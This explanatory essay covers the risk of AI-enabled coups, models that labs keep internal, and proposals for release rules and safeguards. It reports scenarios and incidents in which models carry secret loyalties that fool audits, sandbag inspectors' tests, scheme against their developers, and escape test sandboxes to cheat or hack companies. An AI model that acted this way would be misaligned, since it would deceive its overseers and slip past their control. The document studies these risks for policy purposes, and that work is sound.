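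People with access to the same model may not benefit from it equally. The Forethought report notes that the score of OpenAI's o1 model on a mathematics competition test rose from about 20 percent to about 80 percent when it had more computing power to work on the answers. An executive who controls the chips could therefore get much better advice than an employee or an inspector using the same model.

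The people in charge might also conceal how capable their AI is. When the report came out, no rule required labs to publicly disclose what their internal models could do, and a model secretly loyal to them could deliberately do badly on an inspector's tests.

One scenario in the report follows a company that automates its research, replaces its employees, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build a swarm of tiny drones to attack military and government leaders. The company starts with a lead in software and has to turn it into money, factories and finally weapons. It needs enough power to take over one country, which is less than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. The report argues that if that country led the world in AI, its new ruler might then be able to dominate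 other countries.

### How much the scenarios prove

All this is historical analogy, threat modeling and storytelling, and nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup. Coups are well documented, with more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010, but most took place in countries with weaker institutions than the countries where frontier labs work. Threat modeling is useful for finding weak points, but it can't show how many people would try to exploit them. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but does not put a number on it.

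Five of the scenarios end in a coup, and three of those begin when a government centralizes AI development. In the most elaborate one, the US government launches "Project Prometheus" and gives its director very broad authority. He replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him, has it build secret loyalties into later systems, and eventually surrounds the White House with combat robots. Only one of the five is about a private company that escapes state control, so the report warns about the labs' overseers as much as about the labs.

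### The committee in "AI 2027"

In the same month, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about a fictional American lab named OpenBrain. In the scenario, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's AI may be working against its makers. The White House, frightened by the AI and by the company's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of executives and officials. The story then splits, and in one ending OpenBrain keeps racing and the AI kills everyone.

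In the other ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain slows down, the government merges its competitors into the company, and the committee grows to between ten and twenty people. Half are technology executives and half are officials, including the president. To restrain one another, they require the whole committee to approve changes to the rules the AI follows, and they let every member read the logs of everyone's conversations with it, so nobody can secretly ask a superintelligence for help against the others. Before an election, the committee gives both major parties equal access to the AI, partly because its members fear that someone would otherwise blow the whistle.

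These are real checks, but they mostly protect the members from each other. The public has to hope the committee is benevolent, and in the story it largely is. The scenario includes a warning that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

AI Futures Project's later essay *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* changes the order of events. In its scenario, OpenBrain's chief executive sees that the government is about to intervene, so he has an unmonitored AI assistant plant secret loyalties in the company's models. A few compliant employees give the assistant the access it needs. When the government creates its committee months later, the AI already works for him, and it talks the other members out of seizing power themselves. Rival labs demand an audit, which finds nothing because the AI can fool the tests.

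The essay gives the team's personal guesses at the probability that a chief executive would use AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over. The guesses range from 2 to 20 percent, and even the lowest is far from negligible. Someone who put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 50 percent would have to halve these figures to get the overall probability.

### One project or several

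Merging the competitors is the simplest way to end a race. Aschenbrenner and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, have called for a government effort modeled on the Manhattan Project. A single American project would have no domestic rival, so it could spend longer on safety. If it pooled the country's chips, it might also get far enough ahead of China to pause. It would also have fewer sites to protect from spies.

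Having more projects can also raise the chance that one of them builds an AI that escapes control. If each of five projects had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 23 percent. Labs use similar methods, so their chances are not independent, but adding careless competitors can still increase the risk.

Davidson and Hadshar disagreed in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Their best guess was that centralizing Western AGI development in one project would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though they were very uncertain. Competing labs have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct and a motive to do so. They also have to sell good AI to stay in business, which gives everyone else some of the AI's power. A single project would probably have closer ties to the White House than any one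 of several projects would, because there is only one president.

They also doubted that a merger would end the race that matters most, the one with China. China might respond by merging its own labs and trying harder to steal American models. If American leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause later, even with a longer lead. Regulation could make labs less reckless without a merger, and some labs might compete to look safe.

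Safeguards on a single project could include letting many companies adapt and sell its models, and limiting its lobbying and its purchases of media companies. Davidson and Hadshar reply that a powerful project could later abandon these policies, whereas a lab with competitors has to keep selling to survive. This argument is good only while the labs remain close. If one pulls far ahead, the public faces the dangers of a monopoly after the labs have already rushed to compete.

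An international project would at least prevent one government from owning the result. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how several governments could develop AGI together, and one of its papers, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty. On a Forethought podcast, Hadshar discussed a US-led coalition modeled on Intelsat, the body countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. Most of this work is closer to notes than to a finished plan, and Forethought does not currently intend to take it further. Sharing votes among countries would spread control, but outsiders would still have no comparable AI to check the project's claims.

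By mid-2026 some people wanted to keep several projects and slow all of them. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would advance over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no lab can credibly slow down alone. A common pace is the most attractive of these options because it would preserve competing centers of power without rewarding whoever rushes most. However, it requires inspectors whom both governments trust.

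### Objections to the coup thesis

The most natural objection is that states have armies and labs don't. Alexander made a version of it in 2015, saying he expected the government to rein in any company that grew too powerful. Forethought replies that antitrust cases often take years, that American law permits a monopoly that has not behaved anti-competitively, and that a rich company can delay political action. Davidson and colleagues also concede that building a secret army directly would be riskier and less plausible for a chief executive than gaining industrial dominance first. The objection seems strong against a lab acting alone until armies automate, but it is much weaker against a president, who already commands the army.

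Physical power also takes time to build. The United States makes about a million cars a month, and *AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of the car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. At that rate, it would take about thirteen months to build as many robots as the country has active-duty troops, roughly 1.3 million. In the scenario, production then reaches a million a month by mid-2028, which would be faster than any past conversion of factories. A plotter would not need to match the whole army and might hack the army's own weapons. But that requires the army to have widely deployed autonomous weapons, which a government can refuse to do.

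Another objection is that rivals catch up. As evidence, Forethought's own researchers note that four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have since. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says one possible result of the first AGI is "not much", because progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. The AI Futures Project has also moved toward expecting closer competition. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) says several companies were competing for the lead at the start of the year, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind. In the essay about the chief executive, OpenBrain's lead is three to six months, and the team accepts that a coup would be harder if competitors stayed close.

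Davidson and colleagues argue that the risk is significantly higher with one leading project but still serious with several. An executive can misuse a model even if a competitor has one just as good, and officials might be able to get access to every project's models. This is fair, but close rivals could audit each other's models and supply armies with independent systems, which would make it much harder to seize power secretly.

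A plotter also has to trust the AI. The AI Futures Project essay assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, but that others cannot reliably tell what its goals are. These assumptions are in some tension, because if nobody can inspect an AI's goals, the plotter can't confirm that it is loyal to him rather than using him. This uncertainty might deter a cautious person, but perhaps not someone reckless enough to attempt a coup.

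One criticism is that fear of a coup can become the excuse for one. A note in *AI 2027* describes how a lab's executives and the president might each reason this way. The executives think they must act before the president makes the AI loyal to himself. The president thinks that nobody voted for the chief executive, so he has to reassert democratic authority first and find a longer-term solution later. Both could be sincere. As in the race between labs, each side acts because it fears the other will act first, and warnings like Forethought's could make this worse by convincing each that the other is about to move. Safeguards that bind both sides reduce this danger, because neither has to trust the other with sole control.

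### The recommended safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want several independent groups to have each important capability, or at least to be able to monitor its use. How widely a capability should be shared depends on the harm it could do in the wrong hands.

| Capability | Who should have or supervise it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few users, with several government bodies supervising them |
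| Hacking | First the people who defend critical systems, then a wider group |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and evaluators |
| Political strategy and persuasion | The public where possible, otherwise all parties and other trusted groups |

Sharing hacking tools with defenders requires someone to choose which defenders get them. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to a model skilled at computer intrusion. This spread the ability to find and repair weaknesses, but Anthropic, a private company, decided who received it.

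The report recommends that labs train their models, including those they use internally, to refuse to help with coups. It also recommends that labs build security that even senior executives cannot switch off and let outside groups test the models for hidden loyalties. It says governments should buy military AI from more than one provider, make sure the providers do not all rely on the same underlying model, and never let one person command enough autonomous weapons to seize power. If a government creates a single project, the report recommends that the legislature and courts supervise it, ideally along with allied countries.

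Someone also has to decide what the AI should do when its rules are unclear. Davidson and colleagues warn that if powerful AI always deferred to a committee, the committee itself could stage a coup. This is a serious problem in "AI 2027", where the Oversight Committee's orders override those of everyone else in the project. Davidson and colleagues suggest testing the rules in advance against a huge number of strange and controversial cases, though they admit that the tests will miss some.

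The AI Futures Project thinks an appropriately concerned government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing dangerous goals of its own. The project proposes starting with transparency about what happens inside the labs and later adding tamper-proof monitoring of every employee, with no single person or AI understanding the whole system. Timing is difficult because in the project's own story, the chief executive acts as soon as he sees oversight coming. Forethought also accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, and wants them in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

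## Models that labs use but the public does not have

The chief executive in the AI Futures Project's story gets his power from a model that nobody outside his company can use. Writing for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that such models would become normal. They expected companies to run their most advanced systems internally first, and thought that a growing number might never be released.

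Stix and colleagues' reasoning was mostly economic. AI researchers do the scarcest and most valuable work in a lab, so a very capable model is worth most when it does that work. The leading lab then has a better research workforce than its competitors, which extends its lead. They thought labs might release less as this advantage grew, but in April 2025 they could point only to early signs, such as Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code.

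They described two dangers, one of which is loss of control. A "scheming" model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. If a lab unknowingly uses such a model for AI research or replaces safety researchers with it, the model gains resources and influence over how its successor is built, while the people who should catch the problem rely on its work. Apollo discussed handing work over to AI again in a November 2026 paper.

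The other danger is that a company could gain great power before anyone outside noticed, and democratic institutions could then break down, gradually or suddenly. Forethought also fears this, but Stix and colleagues emphasize surprise more. Governments and voters prepare for the AI they have seen, which may be several generations behind a company's latest model if progress inside that company speeds up sharply.

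Stix and colleagues recommended that labs test models for scheming before using them internally, limit which employees can use them, and set up a board to oversee their use. They also wanted labs to describe each model to selected government agencies before using it. In return, the government could offer labs access to energy and better security. Most of these measures would leave the lab supervising itself, as DeepMind's boards did. Only the reports would give anyone outside the lab information about its models, and they would not give the government power to stop the lab.

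### Why testing before release comes too late

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, had already criticized labs and outside evaluators for usually concentrating their tests on the period just before a model's release, though it did such testing itself. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which METR published in January 2025, compared this practice to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests make sense when the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful model can hurt people who have never used it, even before its release.

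METR gave three ways this could happen: thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue its own goals while the lab was training or using it. The risk of theft is the hardest to remove. A lab can end the risks of using a model by no longer using it, but thieves can still steal the model as long as the lab keeps its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

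The researchers therefore wanted labs to forecast what a model could do before training it, and to test it for dangerous abilities before most employees could use it. They also asked for tighter security, published rules on internal use, and much stronger protection for whistleblowers. They argued that the public had a right to know what labs were building, partly because knowledge helps people defend themselves. For example, someone who knows that AI can make photorealistic images of any scene can be suspicious of a shocking photograph.

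METR wanted labs to make public how they decide what to build and how they handle the risks, which they can explain without revealing their methods. It did not ask them to publish everything. Hiding a model's abilities gives some protection, and people who find a software flaw do not have to announce it at once.

### Safeguards missing inside the labs

When Stix and colleagues wrote, there was no public evidence about how carefully labs treated their internal models. The evidence that had emerged by the summer of 2026 was unfavorable. In July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's models were behind the attack. They had broken out of the closed system in which the company was testing them, so that they could cheat on the test. The same month Anthropic said that its Claude models had hacked three companies during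 tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it had intentionally not enabled its safeguards for the test, and that Anthropic admitted Claude was running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions.

Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank, discussed these incidents at a briefing in Washington on September 29. Chan said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought missing safeguards may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but did not say which. He also doubted that the test results labs publish before releasing a model show how they have used it internally. If he is right, those results describe a version with its filters on, while employees may have been using one without them for months.

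Labs can partly defend turning off a model's refusals during testing, because testers can't find out whether it can break into computers if it refuses to try. But this does not explain why a lab would leave monitoring off, since monitoring a model does not make it less capable. According to Gioino, OpenAI did have monitoring during the Hugging Face incident, and it failed to flag what the agents were doing.

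OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months. The first incident had an outside victim that could report the attack. But if a model misbehaves only on its developer's own computers, there is no outside victim to report it, and the public depends on the developer's honesty. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

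### What insiders told Axios

On November 24, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. According to the article, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problem could be fixed. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

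All of this comes from unnamed people. Mills cites more than two dozen, so a single disgruntled employee is unlikely to be behind it. But people who talk to a reporter about danger are probably more worried than their colleagues, and some of the sources on the debate over training worked outside the two companies. The word "many" could also mean anything from a tenth of the staff to most of it.

A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Both labs therefore have very capable models that the public cannot use, though the proofs are not evidence of whether anyone can control them.

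Neither company denied the account in the replies Mills printed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. Anthropic had by then delayed training a new model so that it could improve security. The spokesperson's point about internal models is essentially the argument METR made in January 2025, and it counts against restricting dangerous models to employees.

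### How far the public is behind

Outsiders can have worse AI than a lab's employees for several reasons. *Model access for third parties* lists some of them in descending order of expected seriousness: a lab may never release its best model, it may release a model only after a period of internal use, or it may have safeguards that restrict the public but not the staff. Only the release delay has a published estimate, and it covers only Anthropic.

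The estimate comes from a chart that METR made while examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. The chart shows the scores of public and internal Claude models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index combines 37 benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) into one number, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and about 300 models, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

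Adding up raw scores would not work, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken them all. The index relies instead on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In a common form of the method, a model with capability *C* facing a benchmark of difficulty *D* has an expected score of

1 / [1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))]

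where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half of the questions right. Given enough results, a computer can find the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that fit best, even with many results missing.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses METR's chart to compare the models available to the public with those available to Anthropic's employees on each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about five points. Accounting for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn its Fable model raised it to 5.4, and another variant of the calculation gave 4.5.

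The number of extra correct answers that a five-point advantage produces varies by benchmark. Where the weaker model gets 50 percent, the advantage would raise the expected score to 62 percent if *a* is 0.1, and to 92 percent if *a* is 0.5. The gap is easier to understand as time. On the chart's recent trend, Anthropic's models gain about 29 points a year, a figure that *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) also uses. At that rate, five points is about two months of progress.

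dprkay found smaller differences by looking at particular models. Two internal models had the same dates as public ones and scored only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress. This is compatible with an average of five, because Brinton's figure also covers periods in which employees had a new model and the public was still waiting for anything like it.

The true gap could be larger, because the chart dates an internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, and a small research team may have had it earlier. The gap could also matter less than it seems, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. He adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Brinton's figure also stops in September, before the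 breakthroughs that Axios's sources described, so it is weak evidence about the models that worried them.

Even a two-month delay in release can mislead the public about how fast AI is improving. Someone who sees only the public models can argue that Claude made one big jump in 2026 and otherwise improved at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this reading was defensible until METR added the internal models, which make it look wrong. A government that wants to know whether AI research is accelerating therefore needs data that labs do not normally release.

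Even if everyone had the same model, those with more computing power could do much more with it. The researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies devote about 10,000 times as much computing power to their own AI as ordinary users have. The figure is rough, but the problem is the same one Forethought raised about executives who control the chips.

Anthropic itself acknowledges that the world can't see what is going on inside AI labs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These measurements would be useful, but none would directly show how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one.

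Outside inspection can still leave the public without important evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason in a race. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but the public still has to take them partly on trust.

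### A rule that models must be public first

Amodei had suggested a waiting period before a lab may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. To close the gap between the models labs use and those the public has, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed that the public have the new model for at least 90 days before the lab can use it this way (*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, 2026). If each model needs the help of the one before it, a lab could develop at most about four generations a year under this rule.

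Under the rule, a lab could spend as long as it liked making a model honest and building filters against misuse. It could also withhold the model permanently, but then it could not use it to build the next one. Brinton had made nearly the same proposal a week earlier. He did not expect it to slow AI enough by itself, but he thought it was clear, would do little harm to the labs' revenue, and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

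Patel thinks the rule is necessary because a lab that follows its incentives will release models that lag further and further behind the ones it uses internally. This is partly because faster progress widens the gap even if the release delay stays the same. If Claude gains 29 points a year, a two-month delay leaves the public about five points behind. Anthropic's earlier pace was roughly half that, according to METR, so the same delay would have left the public about two and a half points behind.

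Patel expects the delay to grow as well. A lab that wants to sell a model has to build filters and a user interface, set it up securely with cloud companies, consult its lawyers, and train it to make slides and animated videos. This work slows the lab down because AI research requires little of it. Releases may also become unpopular. Patel thinks AI could begin to take over some white-collar jobs completely in a year or two, though he notes that the labor data do not show this yet. If every release puts another group of people out of work, the labs will expect a backlash, which they can avoid by improving their models in private.

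Revenue from customers may come to matter less to labs than reaching superintelligence first. Patel cites a leaked letter from Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's investment fund. The fund estimated that Anthropic itself accounted for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. It also estimated that more than 70 percent of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments or the company's own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates, but they fit the prediction Stix and colleagues made.

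Patel may underrate how much the labs need customers. Anthropic's revenue helps pay for its chips, and a lab that stopped releasing good models would lose sales to competitors that kept releasing them. This pressure to release applies only while the leading labs' models are close in capability. A lab that is far ahead can keep its best model for internal use and sell its second best, which may still be better than anything else on the market.

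### Misuse and foreign rivals

Patel argues that a lab which can't control a model well enough to release it to the public certainly shouldn't let it build the next one. He is answering the objection that some models are too dangerous to release because a determined user might get past the safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon. He compares using such a model inside the lab to deciding that a dog is too dangerous to take to the park and leaving it at home with a baby. If a lab's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a weapon, he says, they can't be trusted to catch it sabotaging its successor. He thinks that making a model safe for the public is only part of making it safe to do AI research.

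This argument is persuasive about models that act on their own, but less so about malicious users. Suppose one person in ten million would try to build a biological weapon. A product with a billion users would have about a hundred such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would almost certainly have none. So a lab could have a well-behaved model that is safe for its staff to use but not for the public. Under Patel's rule, the lab would have to stop using that model to build successors until its filters were good enough for public release. That might take years, though Patel would probably consider the delay a benefit.

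AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found the essay convincing but doubted that three months of public use without incident would show that a model was safe for AI research. That doubt seems right, because members of the public mostly ask a model for help with their own work, and few could give it control of a data center. Public use would expose ordinary faults faster than a small test team could, but it would not test a model in the job that worries Patel most.

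Another difficulty is that a Chinese lab could use a new American model for research during the 90 days that American labs would have to wait. Patel suggests that public versions might refuse to do frontier AI research, but a well-funded lab would be very determined to get around this safeguard and might succeed. Its engineers could also train their own model on the released model's answers. The rule would therefore work better if China adopted a similar one.

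Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, understands the proposal but fears that its incentives would be "too perverse". For example, the 90 days begin when the public gets the model, so a lab in a hurry has a reason to release it before the filters are ready. A lab might also release a version that is barely usable or extremely expensive and claim to have complied. Someone would have to decide what counts as a release and which models are the same, and inspect the lab to check what its researchers were using.

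annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a wait that does not involve the public. A lab would send an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint that identifies the exact version of a model without revealing it. For a fixed number of days afterward, the lab could test that version but not use it for anything else. The wait might start at ten days and rise to 90. The auditor could allow an exception in an emergency, for example if a new version was needed to stop a harmful model that was already doing damage.

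This private wait avoids giving a dangerous model to criminals or foreign labs, and the fingerprint makes it harder for a lab to test one version and use another. But Patel wants release partly to alert voters and governments, and partly to prevent one company from having much better AI than everyone else. A private wait would help alert them only if the auditor published what it learned, and it would do nothing to prevent one company from getting far ahead.

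Patel and Brinton also think that openness would calm the race. Fear of what a competitor may be hiding can speed one up, as it did with Soviet missiles. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, labs that learn they are nearly level may cut their safety work to get ahead, so revealing every lab's best models might make a close race worse unless there is a limit on pace. Patel's rule includes such a limit, which is a point in its favor.

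### Findings too dangerous to publish

In late 2026, AI found information that can do harm as soon as the wrong person has it. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. If someone announces a serious weakness in a method that millions of computers use, criminals and spies can start exploiting it at once, but replacing the method takes years.

Anthropic published one set of results on November 30, in four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, including a new attack, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the new American standards. The panel expected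 the attack to improve but still advised people to keep moving to the new methods.

The findings that remain secret are weaknesses in cryptography now in use. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about them and say they pose no immediate threat to the public. American officials then urged a faster switch to newer methods, although they too saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026).

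On December 5 the two labs published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

In this case, the labs are withholding particular facts until people can protect themselves, much as METR described for software flaws, and they have admitted that the findings exist. A lab can do this without hiding which models it has, how capable they are or what it uses them for. But it has a reason to keep a model from the public if that model could easily find the same weaknesses again. Under Patel's rule, the lab would then have to make the model reliably refuse before using it to build a successor.

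It is less clear who should be told. A few officials now know something that voters and most companies do not, because two labs chose to tell them. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to keep some weaknesses unrepaired. If it supervised the only team allowed to look for such weaknesses, it would gain a powerful tool with very little public scrutiny. *Model access for third parties* suggests that it might be good for the government to have the best internal models, but expresses a little concern about the government having much better access than the public.

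The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). The measured gaps between models support her view. If Anthropic's internal models are about two months ahead of its public ones, and the best downloadable model is 93 days behind the public ones, as Raschka calculated, then anyone may be able to download a model as strong as the internal ones within about five months. The two figures come from different indexes, and a model that is equally strong overall may be worse at cryptography. But if the estimate is roughly right, keeping the findings secret gains only a few months, which help only if banks, companies and governments use them to replace the weak methods.

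## How far ahead any one lab is in late 2026

A secret model gives its owner an advantage only until someone else builds one as good. The leading labs have been catching up with one another within weeks or months, judging by the models that outsiders can test.

### First place in autumn 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives each model the same set of tests and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. Many of the tests imitate office or programming work. In one, GDP.pdf, a model answers questions about 100 documents totaling 4,592 pages. Experts wrote 1,275 marking criteria, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion that applies to it. In September, Artificial Analysis added a test of workflow automation. Its questions are private, so developers can't easily train their models on them.

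In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 60 points. Fable was unavailable at the time, so the best model people could use was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 53. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28, although only selected users could try it, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 and regained first place with 65 points. By November 18, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, just behind it.

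In about two months, first place went from a tie between Anthropic and OpenAI to Google, then back to Anthropic. Google's best model ranked tenth in early September, but the lab reached first in eight weeks, so it was never very far behind. Anthropic has been at or near the top throughout, so the changes do not mean that the labs are interchangeable.

The scores are easy to misread. Fable 5's score fell from 60 in June to 50 in September because Artificial Analysis had introduced new tests. Models with equal totals can also have different strengths. In the same month that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied overall, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra fully completed 33.2 percent of the tasks on GDP.pdf, compared with 26.2 percent for Fable 5.1.

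Tests can also be too easy to reveal a lead. If two models both get nearly everything right, they will score about the same even if one is much better. The abilities most relevant to AI research would matter most if one lab were pulling away, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

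### How far behind the downloadable models are

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. The time it takes such a model to match the best commercial ones is a rough measure of how long a lead in publicly released models lasts against everyone else.

Raschka measured this delay with a separate Artificial Analysis index that keeps a common scale over time. For each downloadable model, he looked for when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on November 4. No better downloadable model had appeared by December 3, 29 days later, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

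The lag therefore grows by a day every day and drops when someone releases a better model. Raschka's figures for the lag at release are better for comparing models over the years: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3. They show no steady trend. They also overstate how far behind Moonshot was, because testers already had scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro by October 23. On that date, Moonshot was about seven weeks behind Anthropic's public models.

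The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had found a similar gap in July through its own tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The closed models that performed about as well as the best downloadable ones were four to seven months older, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

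General scores may show a shorter lag partly because developers prepare their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with hidden questions. If that pattern still holds, Raschka's three-month figure probably understates the gap in real work.

A model that is six months behind can still do serious damage. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the downloadable model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. The lag measures how long the leader has a better model, but it is a much weaker guide to what the follower can do.

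### Leads that public scores cannot show

Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which also affects comparisons between the leading labs. If one lab releases each model as soon as it is ready and another waits four months, the second lab is four months ahead when their public models are equally capable. In mid-2026, Anthropic's employees had models about two months ahead of the public's, but neither OpenAI nor Google has a comparable published figure, so any of the three could be a few months ahead despite a tie on the index.

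Simultaneous discovery gives a little evidence about the hidden models. In October both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in computer science that any method for solving the logic problem 3-SAT must take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that an internal Claude model had found the central idea on October 16 with no human input.

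OpenAI and Anthropic solved the same famous problem in the same month, which suggests that their unreleased models were close. That timing would be odd if one lab's private models had been a year ahead of the other's. This is better evidence about unreleased models than the public rankings are, but it is only one problem, in a subject where a computer can check the answer. The labs also chose when to publish, and one of them could have kept other results to itself.

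### How knowledge spreads

Labs stay close partly because ideas are hard to keep in one company. They spread most simply when researchers change jobs. Even without taking any code, a researcher who moves knows which approaches worked and which failed, and can help a new employer avoid repeating the failures. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, so it had some of this knowledge from the beginning.

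Ideas used to spread between labs faster through published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, in a 2017 paper, and every competitor could use it. The labs now keep more of their methods secret, so a new idea of that importance might stay inside one company for longer. But competitors can still learn from a released product that something is possible, which is often enough for them to decide where to put their own effort.

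In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is usually much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing products.

In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official says Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.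 The US government and Chinese developers have opposing interests in how important distillation appears.

A follower can distill a model only if it can query it, so a lab that reserves its best model for its own staff blocks this route, short of theft. Followers caught up quickly in years when labs sold access to nearly all their models, so that record may be a poor guide to a period when labs hold more back.

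### How a fixed gap in time can become a large gap in capability

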